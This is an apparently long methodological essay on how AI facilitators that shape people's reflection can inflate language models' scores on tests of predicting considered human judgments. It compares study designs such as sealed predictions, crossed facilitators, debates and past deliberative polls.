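A stable model can also be a poor one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for a stable model converge on the one with the highest performative risk. Retraining on the latest data would not reveal the problem, because a stable model is already the best fit to those data.

Checking a model's calibration would not reveal it either. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Perdomo proves that a model can pass a much stricter version of this check while explaining none of the variation in people's answers. In an extreme case, each person favours resuming with exactly the probability the model announces. A model that announces 50% for everyone is then perfectly calibrated but gives no information about who will favour what, while one that announces 100% is also calibrated and never makes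 a mistake, because everyone then favours resuming.

Neither model has used any information about the people it describes, but the second gets a perfect score. Perdomo observes that someone who sees only the data that follow such predictions might conclude that the model was a great predictor and influenced nobody. To detect the influence, researchers need judgments from people whom the prediction could not have affected, such as participants in a study that seals its predictions until the labels are final.

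## Does a facilitator from another developer make the labels independent?

A researcher who worries about circularity can run the reflection with one company's model and test another's. If an OpenAI model questions the woman about the two reactors and the researcher tests a Google model, the Google model hasn't directly influenced her answer. But the labels are independent only if the two models don't lean the same way. If both lean towards resuming construction, the OpenAI model can still move her towards the answer that the Google model predicts. The more often models from different companies share a lean, the less this remedy helps.

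### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

On factual questions, different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On average, this happened 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face, compared with the 33% and 13% expected if models chose randomly among the wrong answers.

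Changing the developer made little difference on Helm. Two models of average accuracy from different companies picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and sharing a developer added only two percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, since a model one standard deviation more accurate than average picked the same wrong answer as an average model about 5.5 points more often. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added about seven points and sharing an underlying design added about eight. Most of these models are now old, but if the link with accuracy still holds, the capable models that researchers most want to use are also the most likely to share mistakes.

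Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Two unrelated models can both choose a tempting wrong answer, and people might too, so random choice is a weak baseline. The measure is also uninformative for "support or oppose" questions, because two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. For those questions, the relevant test is whether the models are wrong about the same people.

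Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well job applicants suited various jobs, which is closer to a judgment than to a fact. The models tended to differ from the researchers' own ratings in the same direction. The correlation between two models' differences was about 0.65, where 1 would be perfect, and sharing a developer made no significant difference to it. Part of that correlation comes from the method, because an unusual human rating makes every model appear to err in the same direction.

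In the annotation study, Schroeder and colleagues also compared the two models with each other. GPT-4's themes matched Llama's with an F1 of 0.62, while the models scored 0.47 and 0.44 against people's unassisted labels. (An appendix lists scores for individual themes that average 0.44, but the precision and recall beside them give 0.62, so the listed scores are probably an error.) The models therefore agreed more with each other than with people, but the workers' inconsistent labels would lower both models' scores against people even if the models shared no bias.

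### Do they offer people the same ideas?

A facilitator may also supply arguments and draft statements. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots. They converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and scored the similarity of pairs, with 1 for identical meaning. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they suggest that companies may share sources of training data or train on text that other models wrote.

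These scores are weaker evidence of convergence than they seem. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that two answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, the level the earlier study used as its main sign of convergence. Pairs in the earlier study passed that level two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

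Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80% of the answers compared it to a river, but many people might do the same. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried. They leave open whether models really are converging. If models are converging, a woman who asks for the case for nuclear power will hear much the same arguments whichever company's model she talks to.

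### Do they move people in the same direction?

In DeliberationBench, Hewitt and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with one of six models, each from a different company, and tested whether the models' effects differed on each of 12 topics. Only the difference on US emissions targets was significant (p = 0.01), and it was no longer significant after correcting for the 12 tests. Even if all the models had the same effect, there would be about an 11% chance of at least one result that strong.

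The study found no significant difference between the models, but it could have missed sizeable differences because only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. If the changes in people's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the 0-to-10 scale, the estimated difference between two models on a single proposal would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points either way. That is about two thirds of the average change in a person's rating on national politics. Hewitt and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that models' political biases are highly correlated, which makes a shared lean more plausible.

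Even if the models move people in the same direction, the cause may be the evidence they present. A human moderator who presented the same evidence might have moved people just as far. The shared lean would then often match the answers people would have reached without AI, and it would inflate scores less.

The charity study also compared models, but it provides little evidence on whether they push groups in the same direction. In its smaller experiment, each of 68 groups had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators in different rounds. Parisi and colleagues do not report how groups divided the money with each model. They mention one shift, an increase for an animal charity with Gemini, but they measured it against groups without a facilitator, which the smaller experiment did not include. The drop for the Global Fund for Women came from the main experiment, which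 used only Gemini.

The three models differed in how often they intervened. Claude averaged two messages per five-minute discussion and Gemini averaged six. Two facilitators with the same lean could therefore have different adoption rates.

### Pairing every facilitator with every tested model

A *crossed design* can measure how much a change of facilitator helps. Researchers randomly assign participants to reflect on the same questions with one of several models or without AI. They then compare each tested model's predictions with every group's labels. With three models, they need four groups of participants and get 12 scores.

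Suppose that models X, Y and Z each have an accuracy of 0.60 on unassisted labels, and that each settles 15% of the answers when it facilitates. Each model always predicts its own lean, and its predictions match the other two models' leans 80% of the time. The formula for accuracy on assisted labels then gives these scores:

| Facilitator | Score of model X | Score of model Y | Score of model Z |
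|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Model Y | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Model Z | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| No AI | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Each model scores 0.66 on the labels it helped to produce and 0.63 on labels that another model helped to produce. The true inflation on a model's own labels is six points, but researchers who left out the bottom row, for reflection without AI, would see a gap of only three and might conclude that changing the facilitator removes the whole problem. The other three points are present in every score in the top three rows, so researchers who cross the models also need the bottom row to detect them.

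The part that crossing reveals is the adoption rate multiplied by the difference between how often a model's predictions match its own lean and how often they match another model's. If only the second of these figures changes, the results are as follows:

| How often predictions match another model's lean | Score on another model's labels | Gap that crossing reveals | Inflation that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
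| 1.00 | 0.660 | 0 points | 6 points |
| 0.80 | 0.630 | 3 points | 3 points |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 6 points | 0 points |
| 0.52 | 0.588 | 7.2 points | −1.2 points |

In the top row, all the models have the same lean, and every assisted score is 0.66, which is six points too high. Readers could mistake the matching scores for proof that the facilitator doesn't matter.

The bottom row shows that a facilitator can distort the score even when its lean is unrelated to the tested model's. Suppose each question has two answers, and both the tested model's predictions and the facilitator's lean match people's unassisted answers 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of questions. The tested model then loses about a point, because the facilitator moves some people away from answers that the model had predicted correctly.

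The parser experiment by Berzak and colleagues was a small crossed design, with a human answer key in place of the row without AI. Scoring each parser against the other parser's key instead of its own removed about 70% of Turbo's score inflation and about half of RBG's.

No published study appears to have reported a full crossed comparison of language models on labels from real reflection. Schroeder and colleagues have the labels needed for such a comparison in annotation, but they didn't score either model on the labels made with the other's suggestions. They released their annotations, so anyone could calculate how Llama scores on the labels made with GPT-4's help, and how GPT-4 scores on those made with Llama's, without recruiting new annotators.

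A crossed study of reflection would need many participants. Researchers would need about 4,000 labels from each of the two facilitators to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.66 and 0.63 for one tested model, and more if people reflected in groups. Combining the results for all the tested models would help, but three models wouldn't provide three times as much information, because their predictions overlap.

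### When changing the model is still worthwhile

In the worked example, switching to another company's model halves the inflation without requiring more participants. The switch still doesn't justify a claim about how accurately a model predicts considered judgments, because a researcher who sees only the score of 0.63 can't tell that the unassisted accuracy is 0.60.

Changing the facilitator is more useful for ranking models. If all the tested models match the facilitator's lean equally often, their order stays the same, although the gaps between their scores shrink. With an adoption rate of 15%, a four-point lead on unassisted labels shrinks to 3.4 points. A researcher should avoid a facilitator from the same developer as one of the tested models, because that model may match the facilitator's lean more often than the others do. Using a different developer doesn't guarantee that the models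 will match it equally often.

Kim and colleagues tested an extreme case, equivalent to an adoption rate of 100%, by using one model's answers as the answer key for other models. This raised the scores of models less accurate than the "judge" model, especially those from the same provider or family, and lowered the scores of more accurate ones. If the judge is right on 80% of questions and a tested model on 90%, then on at least 10% of questions the tested model is right and the judge is wrong, so those correct answers count as errors. A facilitator with a strong influence could similarly hide the advantage of a model that is more accurate about people.

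Researchers could also divide the participants equally among several facilitators. In the worked example, each tested model would then score 0.64, so none would gain an advantage over the others, but all the scores would still be four points too high. Jiang and colleagues similarly warn that combining models may not bring real diversity if the models' training overlaps.

Researchers can choose a facilitator more reliably by measuring each candidate's lean than by checking which company developed it. Kim and colleagues advise checking each pair of judge and tested model against known correct answers, and a small pilot could do something similar for reflection. Some participants would reflect with each candidate facilitator and others without AI, and the researchers could then estimate which way each candidate moves people. The pilot needs participants because a model's stated opinion may differ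 from its effect in conversation. The researchers would then look for a candidate whose lean matches the tested model's predictions about as often as people's unassisted answers do, because the formula gives no inflation in that case.

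## Is reflection without AI the right standard?

Score inflation uses a model's score on unassisted labels as the baseline. A critic could object that these may be the worse labels. Suppose the woman wants to halt the two reactors because she wrongly believes her country has nowhere to store the waste. A human moderator who doesn't know the facts lets the claim pass, but an AI facilitator corrects it, and she decides construction should resume. If the model had predicted that decision, it seems odd to call its success inflation, because it may have predicted what she would think once she knew the facts.

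### The case for assisted reflection

The critic can first argue that no judgment is free of outside influence, even without AI. *Constructive Alignment* reviews decades of research on how people's stated preferences change with the way researchers ask for them. People favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even if the odds are identical. Their preferences among options also depend on whether they choose between them, rate them or put a price on them. On this evidence, the leaflet and the questionnaire also help to form the woman's answer, and an AI facilitator is one of several influences.

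AI may also be a better influence than the alternatives. Tessler and colleagues point out that people with more time and knowledge can dominate citizens' assemblies, and they expect AI to help participants find trustworthy information. Hewitt and colleagues cite some evidence that it can: a 2025 study by Luettgau and others found that conversations with AI raised people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet themselves. But if a search works equally well, people could get the missing facts without an AI facilitator.

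DeliberationBench provides the most direct support, because its chatbots tended to move opinions in the same direction as deliberative polls had. This link also held within groups defined by party or starting opinion. Hewitt and colleagues argue that the polls are a good influence because people with opposing politics can accept the procedure without agreeing on what the outcome should be, participants learn about the subject, and they change their minds mainly for reasons they endorse.

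Hewitt and colleagues accept that a model could do better than a poll, for example by giving someone information that moves her in the opposite direction. They think a model shouldn't be penalised for that, and they recommend investigating large differences one at a time. They would worry more if a difference benefited the company that made the model. This could easily happen, since 34 of their 65 proposals concern chatbots, including whether chatbots should use people's past conversations without telling them.

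### Human moderators influence people too

A researcher who avoids AI facilitators will usually rely on human moderators, who have their own biases. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) tested moderators' influence on 107 students in a politics course at Yale University. In small groups, each moderated by a graduate student, the students spent 15 minutes discussing whether the course should require three short papers or one short and one long. They then took a binding vote on the question, without knowing they were in an experiment. Some moderators stayed neutral, while others read out three brief statements in favour of one option and nodded or shook their heads as the students talked.

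With neutral moderators, 17% of students voted for the long paper. Moderators who argued for it raised its share by about 20 percentage points. If nobody moved the other way, about a quarter of the students who would have chosen the short papers adopted the moderator's view. In a second vote, on exams, moderators who argued against the popular option cut its share by about 20 points. Some moderators said the script left them feeling paralysed, so they might have had more influence if they could have spoken freely.

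These estimates are rough. The margin of error on the first is about 16 points either way, and the true uncertainty is probably greater, because the analysis treats students as independent even though they had just talked to one another. The moderators also gave reasons for their opinions, so the experiment can't show whether the opinions or the reasons changed the votes.

Other evidence is mixed. Spada and Vreeland describe a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe in which differences between moderators accounted for over a third of the variation in groups' answers. They also cite an experiment that compared active and passive moderators, all of whom kept their opinions to themselves, and found no robust difference in participants' views. Organizers of deliberative polls instruct moderators to be neutral, so the Yale figures probably overstate the influence of a professional moderator.

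Even so, human moderators have one advantage over a single AI facilitator because their leans can differ. If each of 50 moderators shifts support for the reactors in their group by ten points in a random direction, most of the shifts cancel out, leaving a typical net shift of 10 ÷ √50, or about 1.4 points. An AI facilitator that moves every group ten points in the same direction shifts overall support by the full ten.

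Shifts don't cancel out if the moderators lean the same way. Spada and Vreeland suggest that training in conflict resolution may lead professional moderators to favour consensus. Such a preference might explain why laboratory discussions without moderators tend to polarise people while deliberative polls do not. It might also help explain why Democrats and Republicans moved closer together in the polls but not in the chatbot conversations.

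Cancelling also helps only with group totals, because the woman's own label still depends on which moderator she got. A biased moderator makes individual labels worse, but this doesn't favour the tested model unless its predictions happen to match the moderator's bias.

### What a shared direction leaves open

Two processes can move average opinion in the same direction for different reasons. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that models may change beliefs in very different ways than a poll does. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt add that a model could move people in the right direction by giving faulty arguments or presenting only one side. This is a realistic concern because inaccurate claims in the persuasion experiments were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones.

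The comparison also reveals little about individuals. In a group of 100 people, for example, 50 might want to resume construction and 50 to halt it. If a deliberative poll persuaded ten opponents to support resuming, and a chatbot persuaded a different ten, support would rise to 60% in both cases, but 20 people would have different labels under the two methods. A model that predicted every chatbot label correctly would score only 80% on the poll labels.

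The poll's result isn't a fixed target either. Kroner Dale and colleagues have to assume that another random sample of people would have changed their minds in roughly the same way. They don't aim for perfect agreement with the polls, and would worry only if the link were missing or negative. This is a sensible way to look for harmful influence, but a test of predictions needs a label for each person or question.

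### Should a facilitator aim for agreement?

Other critics doubt that a system built to find common ground improves deliberation. Habermas argued that the makers of the Habermas Machine had misunderstood his theory, according to *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), a blog post about a German newspaper report.

Palomo Hernández (2025) explains the alleged mistake in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*. In his reading, Habermas thinks that people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement, but not that they should always reach it. The machine, however, always produces a group statement, so the process cannot end with a finding that the members' positions are irreconcilable. The members also never answer one another. He therefore argues that they change their minds because the machine offers a text it predicts they will accept, without any exchange of reasons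 between equals.

Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but sees problems in a "generator of consensus", such as what kind of agreement it produces and whose moral views it includes. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, concludes from both critics that people must be able to trace and challenge how a statement represents them, not just endorse it. He proposes that every AI-drafted statement include a line naming the conflicts that remain.

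Participants judged the machine's statements less biased than those of human mediators. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra warns that people who trust a machine to be neutral may examine its statements less critically. He doesn't test this, but it fits the greenhouse gas experiment, in which workers with a favourable view of AI accepted more of its supposed mistakes.

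These criticisms apply most strongly to the group statement. If the members hold irreconcilable views, the right label for the group is "no agreement", and the machine can't produce that label. They apply less to the members' private ratings, which still differed after the sessions in most of the first set of groups. Tessler and colleagues also report that the machine's revised statements tended to give minority views more weight than their share of the group, so the statements didn't simply reflect the majority view.

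Palomo Hernández also objects that the design treats people's preferences as already formed when the process begins. The shift in members' ratings suggests that their preferences were still forming. A researcher who uses the later ratings as labels is recording preferences that the machine helped to form, whether or not they are better.

### Why a better label can't test the model that helped produce it

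Even if the critic is right that assisted reflection produces better judgments, the labels can't test the facilitator's own model. The formula for score inflation doesn't include label quality, so in the earlier worked example, the model's score rises from 0.60 to 0.66 whether it informs people about nuclear waste or misleads them.

The critic could reply that 0.66 is still closer to the model's true accuracy because some of the unassisted labels were mistaken. That is possible, but the assisted labels can't confirm it. If the model correctly predicted what the woman would conclude once well informed, she should reach the same conclusion when someone else informs her. An expert could correct her mistake about the waste, and the researchers could compare the model's prediction with her new answer. If the model still scores 0.66 on labels from people informed this way, the critic has a good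 case. If it scores 0.60, the extra 0.06 probably came from the model's influence on the assisted labels, although the expert may have explained the facts less well.

In the parser experiment, blind judges could compare the answer keys because grammar has rules. A question about nuclear power also involves values, so another person's verdict can't settle what the woman should conclude. The critic's argument is therefore a good reason to give people more time and better information, but it doesn't justify letting the tested model provide that information.

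### Four standards and four labels

Researchers could use at least four standards for a considered judgment: what a person concludes alone, what she concludes in a deliberative poll run by humans, what she concludes whichever way the facilitator leans, and what she still endorses later. The first two are both forms of reflection without AI.

Suppose the survey offers the woman three answers: finish both reactors, finish one, or halt both. The model being tested predicts "finish both" and leads her to that answer in an hour-long conversation. Suppose also that the researchers could return her to her original state of mind and apply each standard in turn.

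After an hour alone with a leaflet, she is still worried about waste and wants to halt both reactors. In a deliberative poll, an engineer explains that one reactor is nearly complete, and she settles on finishing that one. When she reflects with several facilitators, she has no stable judgment, because she chooses "finish both" with those that lean towards nuclear power and "halt both" with those that lean against it. Two years after her conversation with the model, both reactors are running, her brother works at the plant, and she says finishing both was right.

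| Standard | Her label | Question it answers | Was the prediction right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection alone | Halt both | What does she conclude from the material and her own thinking? | No |
| Human deliberative poll | Finish one | What does she conclude after balanced information and discussion with other citizens? | No |
| Stability across facilitators | No stable judgment | Does she have a view that doesn't depend on who guides her? | Not scored |
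| Later endorsement | Finish both | Which answer does she stand by after living with it? | Yes |

Reflection without AI takes few resources and keeps the tested model from influencing the labels, but it preserves the person's factual mistakes. A model can then score well by predicting her misunderstandings along with her values.

A deliberative poll corrects more of these mistakes and suits claims about what an informed public would think, but its results can go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left immigration out of their experiment because the relevant information had changed since the last poll. They also acknowledge that the method rests on Western liberal democratic ideas about desirable influence, which people from other traditions may not share.

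### Judgments that survive different facilitators

A judgment that stays the same under facilitators with opposing leans is unlikely to be due to any one of them. Spada and Vreeland similarly recommend pairing moderators who hold different views in human deliberation. The facilitators must really differ, though, and models from different companies may have similar leans.

This standard also favours easy questions. Suppose people give stable answers to 60 questions out of 100, and a model predicts 80% of those correctly but only 30% of the others. Its accuracy on unassisted labels for all 100 questions is 60%, but researchers who keep only the stable ones will report 80%. They should publish the share of questions they dropped. Some of the dropped questions may have had good answers, since a judgment can vary when one facilitator mentions an important fact and another leaves it out.

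Including the tested model among the facilitators can bring back some of the circularity. Suppose people would answer "resume" to 50 of 100 questions and "halt" to the other 50. Reflection with the tested model changes 15 of the "halt" answers to "resume", while reflection with a weaker facilitator changes 5 of the "resume" answers to "halt". The stable answers, which neither facilitator changes, are then 45 for "resume" and 35 for "halt". A model that always predicts "resume" scores 56% on these, compared with 50% on the full set, because the tested model removed more "halt" answers than the weaker facilitator removed "resume" answers.

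### Judgments that people endorse later

Later endorsement is appealing because it lets the person herself decide whether the influence was good. It should also filter out much short-lived persuasion, since most of a chatbot's effect on opinions fades within months. *Constructive Alignment* requires reflective endorsement for a change in someone's preferences to be acceptable, but doesn't treat it as sufficient. The change must also rest on good evidence and stay within limits that guard against manipulation.

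However, a label that the woman gives later isn't independent merely because time has passed. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their original preference was weak or uncertain. She may therefore endorse "finish both" partly because she once said it. Her brother's job may also have changed her view, and so may the same AI if she has kept consulting it.

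Researchers could compare how often people stand by assisted and unassisted answers. Suppose 85% of those who reflected with AI still endorse "finish both" after two years, and 85% of those who reflected without it still endorse "halt both". Endorsement rates would then give the researchers no reason to prefer either set of labels.

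## Which study designs keep the labels independent of the tested model?

The surest way to keep labels independent is to have people reflect without AI. Researchers who want to use an AI facilitator, or to measure its effect, need to combine several precautions, because each blocks only some of the ways a model can influence a label. Some must be in place before anyone starts reflecting, and one is taken weeks afterwards.

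### Seal the predictions first

A *sealed prediction* is one that researchers record before reflection starts and hide from participants and the facilitator until the labels are final. The researchers fix the version of the tested model, its instructions and the information it receives about each person. They collect the model's prediction for each person on every question, then deposit the predictions with a registry that records the date.

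Sealing the predictions prevents them from being self-fulfilling, because nobody can read them, no form can preselect them, and no system can use them to choose statements or end a conversation. It also stops researchers from trying several sets of instructions and reporting only the set whose predictions best fit the labels.

Sealing does not correct for a bias shared by the tested model and the model that runs the reflection. If one model does both, its predictions follow its bias as often as they would without sealing, and it moves people toward that bias just as far, so its score is inflated by the same amount.

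Sealing predictions takes little effort, but it limits what the tested model can know about a person. The Waterloo system predicts people's judgments from its conversation with them, so researchers could not seal its predictions beforehand. A questionnaire can supply some of this information, but answering it may start people thinking. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* by asking people only for their position on a policy before the experiment began. A researcher who needs more background could collect it in a separate survey some weeks earlier.

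### Assign people to an AI, a human or no facilitator at random

Once the predictions are sealed, researchers can randomly assign people to reflect with an AI facilitator, with a human facilitator, or alone with the same materials. They then score the same predictions against each group's labels. Because assignment is random, the score against the AI group's labels minus the score against the labels of those who reflected alone estimates how much the AI facilitator inflated the score. The human-facilitated group helps show whether any facilitator would have had a similar effect.

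This design needs many participants. Researchers need about 1,000 labels from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.60 to 0.66, and more if people reflect together.

Li and colleagues used a similar design with 1,173 Americans. Before a discussion in groups of three, some people spent seven minutes talking to Gemma 4, an open model from Google. Others spent the time on a written exercise or an unrelated video. The written exercise is a better baseline than the video because it covered the same topics as the AI conversation. If the researchers had also sealed a model's predictions of people's answers, they could have measured score inflation.

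Their main result was that groups whose members had talked to the AI scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on an index of discussion quality. However, Gemma 4 both guided people's preparation and scored their discussions. The researchers checked its scores against those of a Gemini model and, for 108 messages, against human judgment. A stronger check would compare the human and AI scores separately for each condition, in case Gemma gave higher scores to the style of reasoning it had encouraged.

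Random assignment has to happen within one study. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) compares facilitators across separate live studies, and participants in the second study began with lower expectations of AI facilitation. The paper adjusts ratings for these expectations but acknowledges that this doesn't make the comparison randomised.

Only the labels from people who reflected without AI are independent, and some of these people may still consult a chatbot on their phones. If a fifth of them do, and it influences them as much as the AI facilitator would, the study will measure a true inflation of six points as 4.8. Supervised sessions prevent this, but they are hard to arrange for a deliberation that lasts several days.

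### Limit the facilitator to questions and vetted facts

A study that needs an AI facilitator can restrict what the facilitator does. Li and colleagues instructed theirs to help people put their views into words, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. It could write only two or three sentences at a time and had no web access. If someone asked for a fact, the researchers had told it to suggest that the person look it up.

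Sending people to a search engine may still expose them to AI-written text, since many search engines now show AI summaries. A stricter design would supply the facts from a list agreed on by supporters and opponents of the reactors. The facilitator could quote only from that list, and the software would record which facts each person saw. Researchers could then check, for example, whether the facilitator mentioned accidents twice as often as electricity prices.

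These limits stop the facilitator from supplying its own arguments or drafting a statement for people to endorse, but it can still choose its questions, which can have an effect. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who talked to the AI changed their opinions after the reflection, while people in the other two conditions changed theirs after the group discussion. This suggests that a facilitator with no arguments of its own can affect when people change their minds, though it doesn't show that the AI moved them towards a particular answer.

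Researchers also have to check that the facilitator follows its instructions. People on opposite sides of the issue would be better placed than a second model to review a sample of the transcripts, because a model that shares the facilitator's bias may classify a slanted question as neutral. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on AI in education, warns against "circular validation", in which one AI system checks another and gives a false sense of accuracy.

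The list of facts takes experts' time, and any misunderstanding it doesn't cover may go uncorrected. A fixed written exercise uses no AI, but in this experiment it led to worse discussions than the AI conversation did, at least by Gemma's scoring.

### Have the AI argue both sides

If people need to hear arguments from an AI, researchers can have it argue for each answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between two statements, only one of them true, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, that share went from 51.3%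 to 48.8%.

The evidence for debate is weaker than these figures suggest. The project had 507 human participants, but the percentages imply that only about 92 people judged these debates and 80 heard the single adviser. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and its final score was not reliably above 50%. The nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores has a margin of error of about 15 points.

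The single adviser may also have strongly influenced people. It argued for the true statement in some runs and the false one in others, so if it was equally persuasive both ways, average accuracy would have stayed the same however many people it persuaded.

Arguing both sides removes the facilitator's bias from reflective labels only if the model argues equally well for each answer. A model that favours resuming construction, for example, may write a better case for it. Carro and colleagues told each debater to stick to its line of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position. Their questions also had known answers, whereas on a question of values nobody can check whether the winning side deserved to win.

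Researchers can reduce this risk by preparing the debate in advance and letting supporters of each answer edit their own side's case. Everyone then reads the same text, but nobody can ask about a personal concern. The debate should also cover every answer in the survey, since an argument between "finish both" and "halt both" may lead people to overlook "finish one". Carro and colleagues hid people's starting beliefs from the debaters, so the AI could not tailor its case to those beliefs.

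A trial run with AI models in place of people would be a poor guide to how a debate affects human labels. When the models were assigned no beliefs in advance, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may have been due to chance.

### Use opposite leans to measure the adoption rate

Researchers can measure how strongly a facilitator influences people by randomly assigning participants to one of two versions, one instructed to lean towards resuming and the other towards halting. Suppose 57.5% of people favour resuming after talking to the pro-resuming version, and 42.5% after talking to the pro-halting one. The 15-point difference is the adoption rate (the share of answers the facilitator determines), if that share is the same for both versions and nobody reacts by moving away from the facilitator's position.

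For example, suppose the facilitator determines the answers of 15 people out of 100. The other 85 answer as they would have done alone and split evenly, so 42.5 favour resuming. The pro-resuming version raises that total to 57.5, and the pro-halting version leaves it at 42.5.

With about 170 people per version, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference. They would need about 750 per version to measure it to within five points either way. If some people react against being steered, the difference understates the adoption rate. For example, the difference would still be 15 points if 18% of people adopted the lean and 3% moved the opposite way.

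This measures the effect of a lean the researchers created, which may be stronger than the facilitator's usual one. They can measure the usual lean by adding a group with the ordinary facilitator and a group with none. If 50% of people favour resuming without a facilitator and 53% do with the ordinary one, the ordinary facilitator's lean moves the total by three points, compared with 7.5 for the pro-resuming version.

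Once researchers know the ordinary facilitator's adoption rate, they can reverse the inflation formula to calculate unassisted accuracy. If the score is 0.66, the adoption rate is 15% and the predictions always match the lean, unassisted accuracy is (0.66 − 0.15) ÷ 0.85, or 0.60. This calculation holds only if the questions the facilitator settles are typical of the test.

The main drawback is ethical, because the researchers deliberately steer people on a real political question. They need informed consent and should explain afterwards what they did. They also can't use the steered answers as independent labels.

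### Ask again weeks later

Researchers can ask the question again some weeks after the reflection and use the later answer as the label. In the persuasion experiments, about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If adoption fades equally fast, an adoption rate of 15% would fall to 6% and score inflation of six points would fall to 2.4.

An effect that remains after the delay could come from insight or from influence, and some effects can last a long time. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* reports that the organisers of the 2021 climate poll surveyed participants and the comparison group again a year later. Among people who considered climate the most important issue, support for Democratic control of Congress was about 10% higher among those who had deliberated. The deliberation may have changed who considered climate most important, so this difference isn't a reliable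 estimate of its effect on any one person.

A follow-up needs a comparison group that answers at the same times, because news and events can change everyone's views. Follow-ups also lose participants. Even in the half-hour sessions run by Li and colleagues, only 1,173 of the 1,465 people recruited finished in a complete group. The losses were similar in all three conditions, and researchers should check whether this is also true in a longer study. If people who regret their assisted answers are less likely to return, assisted answers will look more stable than they are.

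### Use deliberations that have already taken place

Past human deliberations can supply ready-made labels. For example, no current model could have influenced the Shin-Kori poll. Jang and colleagues gave each simulated citizen the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real respondent, but not the respondent's opinion. They compared the simulation with three of the panel's surveys, taken before panellists received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after the three-day session. The table gives the percentage who favoured resuming construction among those who chose a side.

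| | Before information | After materials | After deliberation | Final error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | −15.0 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | −14.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | −10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | −28.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | −22.3 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | −16.2 |

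The final errors average about 18 points, and each has a margin of roughly five to eight points either way. Many of the errors were there from the start, since five of the six models differed significantly from the panel before receiving any information. The study materials then raised the panel's support by 2.3 points, while summaries of the arguments lowered support in five of the six simulations.

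In another version, Jang and colleagues told each simulated citizen which side the real respondent had first chosen, if any. The final errors fell to between 5 and 16 points, mostly because the simulated citizens took the side they were given. Every model still did worse than the no-change rule, which misses by about two points.

These errors were visible because the labels were independent. If GPT-6-sol had moderated the real panel and lowered support for resuming by ten points, its final error would have fallen from 15 points to five even though the model had not improved.

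The test covers only one question, and the simulation had no expert presentations, question sessions or moderators.

These results are also a reason not to use simulated citizens as a cheap source of labels. When Jang and colleagues kept the simulated citizens from seeing one another's arguments, the final shares changed by at most nine points and were still wrong. The labels would also come entirely from a model, so they couldn't be independent of models that share its leanings.

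### Check whether the results are in the training data

Old labels may also be in the tested model's training data. Knowing what the Korean panel had recommended didn't help the six models much, but it could help on another question. A model that knew only the panel's final result could predict "resume" for everyone and be correct for 59% of those who chose a side. Researchers should therefore compare the tested model's score with the score for always predicting the majority answer.

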